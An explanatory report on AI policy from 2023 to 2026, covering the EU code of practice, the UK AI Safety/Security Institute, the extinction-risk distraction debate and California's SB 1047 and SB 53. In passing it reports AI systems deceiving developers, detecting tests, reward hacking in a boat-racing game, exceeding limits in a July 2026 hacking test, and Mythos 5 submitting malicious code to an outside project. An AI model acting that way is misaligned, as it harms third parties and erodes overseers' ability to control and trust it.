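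Companies that sign the safety chapter must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It mentions deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in a model's goals as possible causes. For each risk, a company must decide in advance what level would be unacceptable, test the model, and explain to the Commission's AI Office why the model is safe enough to release. If tests show that a model can disable its own monitoring, for example, the company has to add safeguards or not release the model. This vocabulary comes largely from the alignment research that private donors began to fund in the 2000s and 2010s.

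This emphasis reduced the attention given to other concerns. An early draft of the code included large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks, but the draft of March 2025 moved it to a list of risks that companies could choose to consider. Members of Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested that the drafters were narrowing a law that elected legislators had agreed. The final code requires companies to consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for further systemic risks, but discrimination is still not among the four risks they must always assess. Critics often claim that attention to catastrophe pushes present harms aside, and the changes between drafts are an example. However, the drafters had a legal argument for their choice, since the Act defines systemic risk as specific to the most capable models, and much simpler software can discriminate.

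OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the whole code. Meta refused, arguing that it went beyond the Act. Musk's company xAI signed the chapter on safety and security but rejected those on transparency and copyright. Companies that did not sign still had to comply with the Act, but could do so in other ways.

### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to delay parts of the Act in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Standards bodies had not finished the technical specifications that developers of high-risk systems needed, and companies had complained about cost and uncertainty. The proposal did not include a ban on "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nude images.

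Within weeks, users of xAI's chatbot Grok were producing large numbers of sexualised images of real women, and some of children. The images caused an international scandal, and in January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation. The amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 banned nudification apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material from 2 December. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) describes the ban and the new dates for high-risk systems, 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

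The scandal is the most likely reason for the ban, given the order of events. Campaigners had warned about such apps for years, and a 2024 EU directive already required governments to criminalise the sharing of fake intimate images. After the Grok scandal, legislators could point to identifiable victims, a familiar company and a practice that almost nobody would defend in public, and a ban cost most businesses nothing.

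Discrimination by high-risk systems is a present harm too, but it did not produce the same urgency. Job applicants rarely find out that a recruitment program has rejected them unfairly, and preventing such rejections requires thousands of companies to test their systems and keep records. Those duties were set to apply in August 2026, but legislators postponed them by sixteen months.

The amendment left the duties for models with systemic risk on their original schedule. They had applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine developers in August 2026. The schedule may have stayed the same because these duties affect only a few large developers, most of which had already signed a code explaining how to comply. Fear of catastrophe is another possible reason, but the first is simpler.

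## The extinction statement and the British AI safety summit of 2023

The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, quoted the extinction statement in London six weeks after Ursula von der Leyen quoted it to the European Parliament, and he announced a public institute to test AI systems. His government had promised £100 million for AI five weeks before the statement came out, so the warning did not prompt the funding. But the government had first planned to spend the money on something else.

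### The pause letter and the extinction statement

On 14 March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable language model open to the public. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if necessary. The signatories asked whether people should develop "nonhuman minds" that might replace them and "risk loss of control of our civilization". They also worried about propaganda and lost jobs, and wanted independent audits, liability for harm, marks identifying AI-generated content, and public money for safety research. The institute had counted 27,565 signatures by 5 May, but no leading laboratory paused.

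The letter cited a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues. The four replied within days that imagined utopias and apocalypses were a dangerous distraction from what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers and concentrating power.

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, published its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* on 30 May 2023. The centre had persuaded leading scientists and executives to declare that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed, but no leader of Meta did. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, said people needed to have the conversations that nuclear scientists had before the atomic bomb.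 He also listed misinformation and malicious use among the immediate risks.

According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the organisers wanted to make it easier for people to voice concern about the most severe risks. The statement was easy for politicians to quote because it did not call for any particular law.

### What the government had already done

| Date in 2023 | Event |
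|---|---|
| 13 March | British government announces a taskforce on foundation models |
| 22 March | Pause letter |
| 24 April | Government gives the taskforce £100 million |
| 24 May | Sunak meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
| 30 May | Extinction statement |
| 7 June | Sunak announces a summit on AI safety |
| 18 June | Government appoints a chair and makes safety research a key focus |
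| 26 October | Sunak quotes the statement and announces the AI Safety Institute |
| 1–2 November | Summit at Bletchley Park |

The taskforce predates both public warnings. In the UK government's press release of 24 April, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, ministers said they would spend the money on infrastructure for foundation models and on AI for public services. They wanted "sovereign" British capability and expected AI to raise productivity. They did not mention extinction, and they promised safe and reliable systems mainly so that businesses and the public would trust and adopt them.

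A month later, Sunak discussed the subject with the three company heads. The UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) records that they covered risks from disinformation to "existential threats", and that the taskforce would work on approaches to AI safety. Silicon UK's *Downing Street Acknowledges ‘Existential’ Risk Of AI* called this the prime minister's first public acknowledgement of such a threat. All three company heads signed the extinction statement six days later. Sunak had heard the warning from some of the statement's most prominent signatories before it came out, so the government's later use of similar language is weak evidence that the statement itself changed anyone's mind.

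The statement could still have influenced both the decision to hold a summit and the taskforce's turn towards safety. The UK government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, published eight days after the statement, mentioned that "dozens of leading experts" had just compared the danger from AI to pandemics and nuclear weapons. It also cited talks among the G7 countries in May, the strength of Britain's AI industry and the freedom to act quickly after leaving the EU. Sunak was meeting President Biden in Washington on the day it was published, which gave him a diplomatic reason to arrive with a proposal.

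The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* described the same £100 million in funding, but now said the taskforce would do "cutting-edge safety research" before the summit. Hogarth, an investor, had published an essay in the *Financial Times* in April calling for a slowdown in the race to "God-like AI". Ministers had thus chosen someone who already described the technology in religious terms and wanted to restrain it.

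In the first progress report of the renamed Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), published in September, Hogarth said he had found only one researcher on advanced AI in a department of about 1,500 civil servants. He recruited more from AI companies and safety organisations. Bengio and the director of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, joined the advisory board, and the Center for AI Safety became a partner. By then, people who had organised or signed the extinction statement were helping to decide what the government studied, which probably mattered more than how often ministers quoted the statement.

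In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) came close to stating his own motives. On 26 October, he quoted the statement and then said that when the technology's biggest developers warned of such risks, leaders had a responsibility "to take them seriously, and to act". He presented the institute and the summit as his way of doing so. The speech is better evidence of his motives than a passing reference in a press release, although a politician explaining a decision in public will choose the reasons that make it look best.

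Sunak also gave other reasons for testing AI. He began with weapons, terrorism, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He called losing control of AI the "most unlikely but extreme" case and said nobody should lose sleep over it. He also argued that companies should not be "marking their own homework" and that only governments could properly assess threats to national security. These are good reasons to test AI even if extinction is impossible. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave another, calling the release of ChatGPT a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite whose launch in 1957 shocked the United States into spending more on science.

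The warnings probably helped to direct an existing budget towards safety, and they gave Sunak a justification for the summit. They did not lead him to propose a law. He said Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", because governments could not write sensible laws for something they did not yet understand.

### Bletchley and the institute's first tests

The summit took place at Bletchley Park, where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, as did the European Union. The declaration warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and also mentioned bias and privacy, but not extinction. *AI Safety Institute* (Hogarth, 2024) reports that nine companies agreed to work with governments on testing new models before and after release. The agreement was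 voluntary, and Britain's AI Safety Institute had no power to block a release. Bengio took charge of an international report on the scientific evidence.

The institute took over the taskforce's safety research. As Markson (2023), in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*, reported, the original work of finding uses for AI and building national capability stayed in the government department. By February 2024 the institute had begun testing models before release and had four subjects:

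- whether models help attackers make chemical or biological weapons or break into computers;
- how AI affects individuals and society;
- whether models acting on their own can copy themselves, deceive people or create more powerful AI;
- how easily users can get round a model's safeguards.

The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*, from spring 2024, announced the first published test results, which covered all these subjects except effects on society. Some models had expert-level knowledge of chemistry and biology. Some could solve hacking exercises meant for school pupils but struggled with those for university students. Simple tricks defeated the safeguards of every model tested. The institute was therefore looking for early signs of dangerous abilities, which it could measure without settling whether AI might cause human extinction.

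### From safety to security

Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government elected in 2024, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, at a security conference in Munich. Kyle (2025) told the chair of a House of Commons committee that the new name reflected a focus on risks "with security implications", such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced a new team on criminal misuse and an agreement with Anthropic intended to help the economy grow.

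Kyle also told the UK Parliament that the team's work did not centre on free speech or "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination", and that its priorities had always been the ones he listed. That is only partly true, because Sunak had promised that the institute would explore harms "like bias and misinformation", and effects on society had been one of its four original subjects. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, objected that nobody had explained who would deal with bias now.

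The AI Security Institute continued to research loss of control after its change of name. It now gives seven examples of its research areas, three of which concern loss of control: alignment, control (overseeing systems that may be misaligned) and autonomy. The others are cyber misuse, safeguards, AI's influence on people's views, and society's ability to cope as AI spreads. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found from two years of testing that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. The hacking test that went wrong in July 2026 gave the institute a real case of an AI system exceeding its limits.

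### Three versions of the distraction charge

In June 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial urging people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already posed risks. The philosopher Huw Price replied in *Big bang, low bar* that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. His argument supports paying some attention to extinction, but it doesn't show that doing so has no downsides.

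The charge that talk of extinction distracts from present harms can mean that the public stops worrying about those harms, that governments neglect them, or that funders give less money to people working on them. Each version needs its own evidence. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) shows how much evidence is needed for the claim that such talk increases hype and investment in AI, which then distracts from present harms. ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the fear of extinction, and more investment in AI does not necessarily mean less effort to prevent discrimination.

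### Public concern

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) is the best test of the claim about public concern. Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. In each experiment, one group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as an existential threat, a second read five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a fourth read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

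In the first experiment, Hoes and Gilardi asked how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, various outcomes. They realised that this question might mix up probability and seriousness, so in the second they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. They used all three questions in the third. The table shows the difference in answers between people who had read the extinction headlines and people who had read none. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of comparisons. Researchers usually take a probability below 0.05 as evidence of an effect.

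| Question | Experiment and scale | Difference | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can AI cause existential harm? | First, 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Can AI cause immediate harm? | First, 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| How likely is immediate harm? | Second, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
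| | Third, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| How serious would immediate harm be? | Second, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The extinction headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential harm, and in the first experiment the headlines also increased worry about immediate harm. In the third experiment, regardless of what they had read, participants thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harm than existential harm and rated the potential impact of the two about equally.

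Only one result supports the charge that warnings of extinction distract people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for multiple tests, this difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and about three of these would have passed an uncorrected test by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

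These experiments test only the claim about public concern and don't directly measure any effect on ministers' agendas or research grants, a limit that *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also points out. They measured answers just after people had read five headlines, not after years of news coverage. The rating scales also let participants worry about everything at once, so the results don't show which subject a voter would choose if she could write to her representative about only one.

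Longer exposure can change opinions more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a talk and discussion at Harvard. Their median estimate of the existential risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50 to 70 per cent. But the respondents had chosen to attend, the survey had no comparison group, and the new opinions may not have lasted.

Frightening people does not necessarily get them to act. The Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete* tested campaign messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilise them, and messages about existential risk had the least in every demographic group. The paper concludes that communication centred on extinction has not produced sustained mobilisation, but one test of messages cannot show how long a movement will last. More than 134,000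 people have also signed the Future of Life Institute's 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, about four times as many as signed the pause letter, although signing takes only a minute. If extinction warnings have changed policy, they have probably done so by persuading a few people with access to ministers.

### What AI researchers worry about

Researchers at University College London asked over 4,000 AI researchers in more than 90 countries to answer the question "What worries you most about AI?" in their own words. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that the team sorted 3,718 answers into topics by hand, with Karanam doing most of the reading. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6 per cent, followed by other misuse (9.9), misinformation (8.8) and jobs (7.1). Existential risk came to 3.4 per cent in both academia and industry.

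The survey shows that extinction is seldom AI researchers' greatest worry, which is useful to know when prominent scientists appear to speak for the whole field. But more than 3.4 per cent may take the risk seriously, since a researcher who thinks there is a 5 per cent chance of extinction may still name fraud, which is already happening. The figure also depends on how the team divided the topics. The team counted "alignment and control" (4.0 per cent), "advanced AI" (2.0 per cent) and "disempowerment" (1.0 per cent) separately. Adding these to existential risk gives about 10 per cent, though some answers may be counted twice and not all of them concern catastrophe.

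*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked a different question and got different results. It asked 272 experts to choose, from 24 areas of AI risk, the three that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks led with 26.8 per cent, followed by the centralisation of power with 23.5 per cent, and 21.6 per cent chose dangerous capabilities. These experts specialised in AI risks, so they did not represent the whole field. Neither survey can show distraction, because neither measured how the same people's concerns changed after 2023.

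### Government attention

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) argue in *AI and Ethics* that scenarios of hostile AI takeover are increasingly shaping policy. Their examples include von der Leyen's speech and Bengio's role in drafting the European code of practice. Bengio's appointment matters more because it gave him some influence over the rules, though the Commission could also have chosen him for his scientific reputation.

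Most of the article by Bareis and colleagues is about academic research. They searched two large databases and read 81 peer-reviewed articles on AI and existential risk. Many of the articles calculated probabilities of disaster or assumed that machines would become conscious, but very few considered the chips, money, companies and governments on which AI depends. This criticism is fair. Bareis and colleagues also write that resources spent on one imagined future are inevitably taken from another future or a present problem, but they do not test this claim. Officials could instead take the time from other subjects or hire more people.

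The Bletchley summit is better evidence of a trade-off. Three of the four discussions of risk on its first day dealt with misuse, unpredictable advances and loss of control, and only one covered AI's effects on society, including democracy and fairness. Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* reported experts' complaints before the meeting that the government was concentrating on speculative catastrophes. The organisers replied that other international bodies and national governments were already dealing with bias and misinformation. That division of work was reasonable if those other bodies did their share. In any case, the summit had a limited number of sessions, and the government devoted most of them to the most capable models.

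Outside the summit, governments continued to deal with present harms. Biden signed his executive order, which covered discrimination, privacy and jobs, two days before the summit, and members of Congress introduced bills that year on deepfakes and workers' rights. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee concluded in February 2024 that fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers. The warning suggests that the committee thought such distraction was possible.

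Fear of extinction does not explain the institute's later move away from work on bias very well. Kyle contrasted bias with weapons and crime, and he justified the new name by the government's plans for security and economic growth. Crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse are present harms, as bias is. The European code of practice better supports the charge that fear of extinction draws attention away from present harms, because its drafters made loss of control a compulsory subject and discrimination an optional one.

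Web searches give a rough measure of wider attention. People searched Google for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" more often after the spring of 2023 than between the launch of ChatGPT and the pause letter. Searches for lethal autonomous weapons fell. But interest in AI was growing quickly, so these figures can't show whether searches about bias would have grown faster without the warnings.

### Money

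Some of the best-known groups working on AI's present harms continued to raise money after the spring of 2023, which suggests that talk of extinction did not quickly divert funds from their work. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave Timnit Gebru's institute, DAIR, $1.1 million over two years, compared with $1 million over three years in 2021. It also gave $1.33 million over three years to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI and had received $570,000 over five years in 2021. On the first day of the Bletchley summit, ten foundations announced a joint programme for AI in the public interest. Foundations plan grants months ahead, so the early grants may reflect decisions made before the warnings.

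Money for safety later grew much faster than money for work on present harms, so the share for present harms could shrink without the amount falling. Coefficient Giving had chosen to focus on catastrophic risks long before 2023, so most of its money would probably not have gone to research on discrimination anyway. The claim that the warnings drew money away from present harms is more plausible for donors who entered the field after 2023 and might have funded either cause, but how they would have chosen without the warnings is unknown.

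When the British government turned its taskforce's £100 million towards safety, it did not take the money from a programme against bias, although ministers could have spent some of it on one. They had also promised about £900 million for computing power to help British researchers and companies build and use AI.

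## California's two frontier AI bills

Britain's institute tested advanced models, but the government put no legal duties on the companies that made them. California's legislature tried to impose such duties in 2024 with Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), and opponents called the danger it addressed science fiction. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Exactly a year later he signed a weaker one, SB 53. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, wrote both, so comparing them helps show whether the first failed because of the science-fiction criticism.

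### What SB 1047 required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered AI models whose training both took more than 10^26 calculations and cost more than $100 million in computing. Biden's 2023 executive order used the same calculation threshold.

The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", which included:

- mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
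- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- the same amount of harm from a model that acted with limited human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime for a person;
- other harms of comparable severity.

Before training began, a developer had to write a safety plan, protect the model against theft and be able to shut it down promptly. The shutdown duty applied only to copies the developer controlled, not to those other people had downloaded and ran themselves. Developers could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. From 2026 an outside auditor would check their compliance every year.

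If a violation caused injury, damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the state's attorney general could sue for damages and a fine of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used in training. The limit rose to 30 per cent for later violations. For a model that took $200 million of computing to train, the fine could reach $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a later one.

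### The case against the bill

Some opponents said the risk was imaginary. The Stack's *California pushes forward with AI regulations targeting Big Tech* quotes Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, blaming an "illusion of 'existential risks' pushed by a handful of delusional think tanks". Daniel Jeffries, a commentator on AI, told Ars Technica that the groups behind the bill believed in "the end of the world by sentient machine". He was partly right about the bill's origins, since one co-sponsor was the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, the group that had organised the extinction statement. But none of the harms the bill lists requires a sentient machine, and a cyberattack on a power grid is just as dangerous whether or not the people worried about it also worry about extinction.

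The trade association NetChoice and its allies made a better version of the argument in their *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024). They called the harms "entirely theoretical" because nobody had yet used such a model to cause mass casualties. This was true, but it would also be true of any disaster that a law prevented in time.

Zoe Lofgren, a California congresswoman and the senior Democrat on the House science committee, also criticized the bill as a distraction. In a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), she complained that it dealt with "hypothetical existential risks" while largely ignoring misinformation, discrimination and job losses. But the bill did not keep the legislature from also passing bills on present harms that year, and Newsom signed more than a dozen AI bills in the month before the veto.

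Other opponents thought the bill would burden AI development too heavily. In June, the International Center for Law & Economics' *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter* (2024) objected that developers would have to guarantee before training that nobody could misuse their models. Legislators later replaced that standard with a duty to take reasonable care. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), the investment firm co-founded by the accelerationist Marc Andreessen, told Wiener that the bill would hinder investment and weaken American leadership in technology.

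A third objection concerned open models, which anyone can download and modify. Lofgren argued that if developers were liable for what strangers did with their models, they would stop publishing them, and that no entrepreneur would build on a model its maker could switch off. Academics and company founders also raised concerns about open models in an *Open Letter* asking for a veto. LeCun, who had dismissed predictions of catastrophe, warned that start-ups without open models "will just die", which he called "pretty apocalyptic" (quoted in The Nation, 2024).

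The objection about open models had some merit because a developer cannot recall a model it has published. The final text limited the problem by excluding copies outside the developer's control from the shutdown duty. It also made anyone who spent more than $10 million on substantially retraining a model responsible for the new version.

Finally, opponents wanted the state to regulate uses of AI rather than models. They complained that the focus on models left companies unsure how to comply (Fortune, 2024). In KQED's *California's Most Contested AI Bill Is Up for a Vote*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng said the state should address "concrete risks of actual applications" instead of hypothetical ones. The European Commission had taken this approach in 2021, then found it hard to apply to models that people could use for almost anything.

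### How supporters described the danger

Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell all warned of extinction in 2023. In August 2024, they and the law professor Lawrence Lessig wrote to California's leaders. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) warned of attacks on infrastructure, dangerous weapons and AI agents that act without human direction, but it did not mention extinction.

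They also answered the charge that the risks were science fiction, arguing that if so, companies should not mind being accountable for preventing them. That argument works for liability, which costs little if no harm occurs, but not for audits and safety plans, which cost money either way.

Other supporters were similarly restrained. VentureBeat's *AI safety showdown* describes a letter in which more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies named biological weapons and cyberattacks as risks. Elon Musk cited a "risk to the public", according to Fortune (2024). Nathan Calvin, who worked for the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, told KQED that people could support the bill without believing in an "AI-terminator-wakes-up-and-kills-everyone" scenario.

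More than 125 people from the entertainment industry also wrote to Newsom, including the *Star Wars* actor Mark Hamill and the director J. J. Abrams. But the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) quotes a passage about corporate power, in which they asked the governor to stand up for everyone's wellbeing, "not just for a few Silicon Valley giants".

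In these exchanges, opponents brought up the end of the world more often than supporters did. Supporters may have avoided the subject because they expected ridicule. If so, the science-fiction charge affected how they argued for the bill. The legislature passed the bill anyway. Bustamante records votes of 32–1 in the Senate in May, 48–16 in the Assembly on 28 August, and then 30–9 in the Senate on the amended version.

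### The veto

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to the bill's focus on model size. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so regulating only the largest could give the public "a false sense of security". He also made the argument for regulating uses, complaining that the bill ignored whether anyone was using a system in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and would apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He mentioned the danger of curtailing innovation more briefly and did not mention open models.

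Newsom rejected the science-fiction charge but accepted a milder argument, that the evidence was not yet good enough for this bill. "To those who say there's no problem here to solve", he wrote, "I disagree." He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. But he also wanted regulation to rest on "empirical evidence and science", and contrasted "actual threats" with the bill's approach. His phrase "to guard against demonstrable risks to public safety" appears word for word in Lofgren's letter, so whoever drafted the message had probably read her objections, which included the complaint about hypothetical risks.

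Before the veto, Newsom said he wanted to "maintain our dominance" in technology but felt responsible for addressing the "more extreme concerns that I think many of us have", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024). He also said that the decision on a bill like this "depends on who the last person on the call was". This was partly a joke, but it suggests that he was undecided and that lobbying mattered.

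Facebook and Google spent nearly $800,000 in the first half of 2024 lobbying on SB 1047 and dozens of other policies. More than half a dozen technology executives and investors had each given over $100,000 to Newsom's campaign against his 2021 recall. Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the US House of Representatives, also opposed the bill. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, which gives the backers' account, reports a rumour that she wanted to deny Wiener a victory because he was likely to run against her daughter for her seat. The political scientist Thad Kousser offered KQED a simpler explanation, that officials who could not judge the technology themselves heard many people in the industry call the bill dangerous and thought a veto was safer.

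### The expert report

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that a group of experts would help the state design rules. One of its three leaders was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047 and whose start-up, TIME noted, had received money from Andreessen Horowitz. The reviewers of the group's draft included Bengio and Lessig, who had supported the bill.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) took no position on any bill. It separated risks with established evidence of harm, such as scams, bias and fake sexual images, from those with "unclear but growing evidence", including AI-enabled biological attacks and loss of control. The evidence on weapons and loss of control had grown since the veto. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on a test, and Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude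 Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Researchers had also found models that deceived their developers or detected when they were being tested, though the report called the effects "currently benign".

They also answered the complaint that nobody had yet seen the harm, writing that people do not have to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict reliably that it would do great damage. The principle is sound, but the example makes predicting harm from AI look easier than it is. Physicists could calculate roughly how much energy a bomb would release, but there is no comparable theory for estimating how likely a model is to escape control.

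Because the evidence was incomplete, the report recommended policies that would produce more of it: public disclosure of companies' safety practices, independent assessment, whistleblower protections and a system for reporting incidents. It cited as a warning the cigarette companies that had suppressed research on the harms of their products. Legislators can pass such policies without first settling whether catastrophe is likely, because information about a model's dangers is useful to people on both sides of that question.

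### SB 53

Wiener had introduced SB 53 in January 2025, before the report came out, to protect whistleblowers and plan a public computing cluster. He added transparency rules afterward. The law's opening findings repeat several of the report's principles almost word for word, which is good evidence that the report influenced the law. The table compares SB 1047 with SB 53 as enacted, using the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

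| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 calculations and $100 million in computing | Over 10^26 calculations; most duties only for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Harm | Mass casualties or, for some harms, $500 million of damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident |
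| Safety plan | Required, with a duty of reasonable care | Required, but the developer chooses the safeguards |
| Release of dangerous models | Banned if the risk is unreasonable | No ban |
| Shutdown capability | Required | Not required |
| Outside audit | Yearly from 2026 | Not required |
| Reporting of incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
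| Largest fine | 10 per cent of training cost, then 30 per cent | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 kept the whistleblower protections and the plan for a computing cluster. It also forbids developers to make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. It fines large developers that break their own published safety plans, though they can choose to write weak plans.

The law defines catastrophic risk by both the damage and what a model might do to cause it. The model would have to give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade "the control of its frontier developer or user". SB 1047 covered crimes by poorly supervised models but did not list evading control as a separate danger. The law also requires large developers to explain how they manage the risk that a model they use internally will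 get around their oversight, and to send the state regular summaries of their assessments.

In its bill analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) compared a misaligned AI to the enchanted broom in Goethe's "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", which fetches water until it floods the workshop. The committee also described a real program that learned to score points in a boat-racing game by driving in circles and catching fire instead of finishing the race. The analysis quoted the extinction statement and cited the disaster scenario *AI 2027* in a footnote. It shows that staff thought the broom would help legislators understand the problem, but not that the comparison won any votes. These images evidently did not prevent the bill from passing.

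### The law in force

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains. The public can read companies' published safety plans and reports, but can learn little about how the state enforces the law. Incident reports and assessments of internal use are exempt from public records requests, and the state's first anonymised summary of incidents is not due until January 2027. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will have to depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

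SB 53's duty to report incidents is also narrow. It requires a report when loss of control causes death or injury, or when a model deceives its own developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. It probably did not cover an attack in July 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project, because the model deceived an outsider rather than its developer and caused no known injury. SB 1047 might have covered the attack, because it counted unrequested behaviour by a model as an incident if that behaviour demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

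Federal action could override SB 53. The law does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, and it lets the state accept compliance with federal incident-reporting rules that are at least as strict as its own. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order cannot override a state law by itself; that would take an act of Congress or a court ruling.

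### Why the second bill succeeded

The two bills describe much the same danger, though SB 53 names loss of control more directly than SB 1047 did. Newsom signed SB 53 even though his main objections to SB 1047 also apply to it. SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10^26 calculations, exempts smaller companies from most duties, and regulates models regardless of what people use them for. The industry groups that wanted further amendments had also pointed out the problem with exempting smaller companies, warning of "very real risks" from powerful models made by small developers.

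The biggest change from SB 1047 to SB 53 was in the duties placed on companies. SB 53 mainly requires them to disclose what they do, and many already published similar documents. Anthropic, which had given SB 1047 only qualified approval, supported SB 53 and contrasted it with the earlier bill's "prescriptive technical mandates." A badly chosen threshold also matters less when the main burden is paperwork, which may be why Newsom no longer objected to the threshold.

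The politics had changed too. Newsom now had a report from experts he had chosen, and when the Office of the Governor of California (2025) released it, the office also attacked a federal bill that it said would gut state protections against AI abuses. Signing SB 53 let him oppose Washington without greatly upsetting the companies. Because the evidence of danger had also grown, comparing the two bills cannot prove that lighter duties led him to sign SB 53. But the comparison counts against the idea that the science-fiction charge defeated SB 1047, because the same governor accepted a law that addressed much the same danger but required less of the industry.

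## Federal AI policy in the United States, 2023 to 2026

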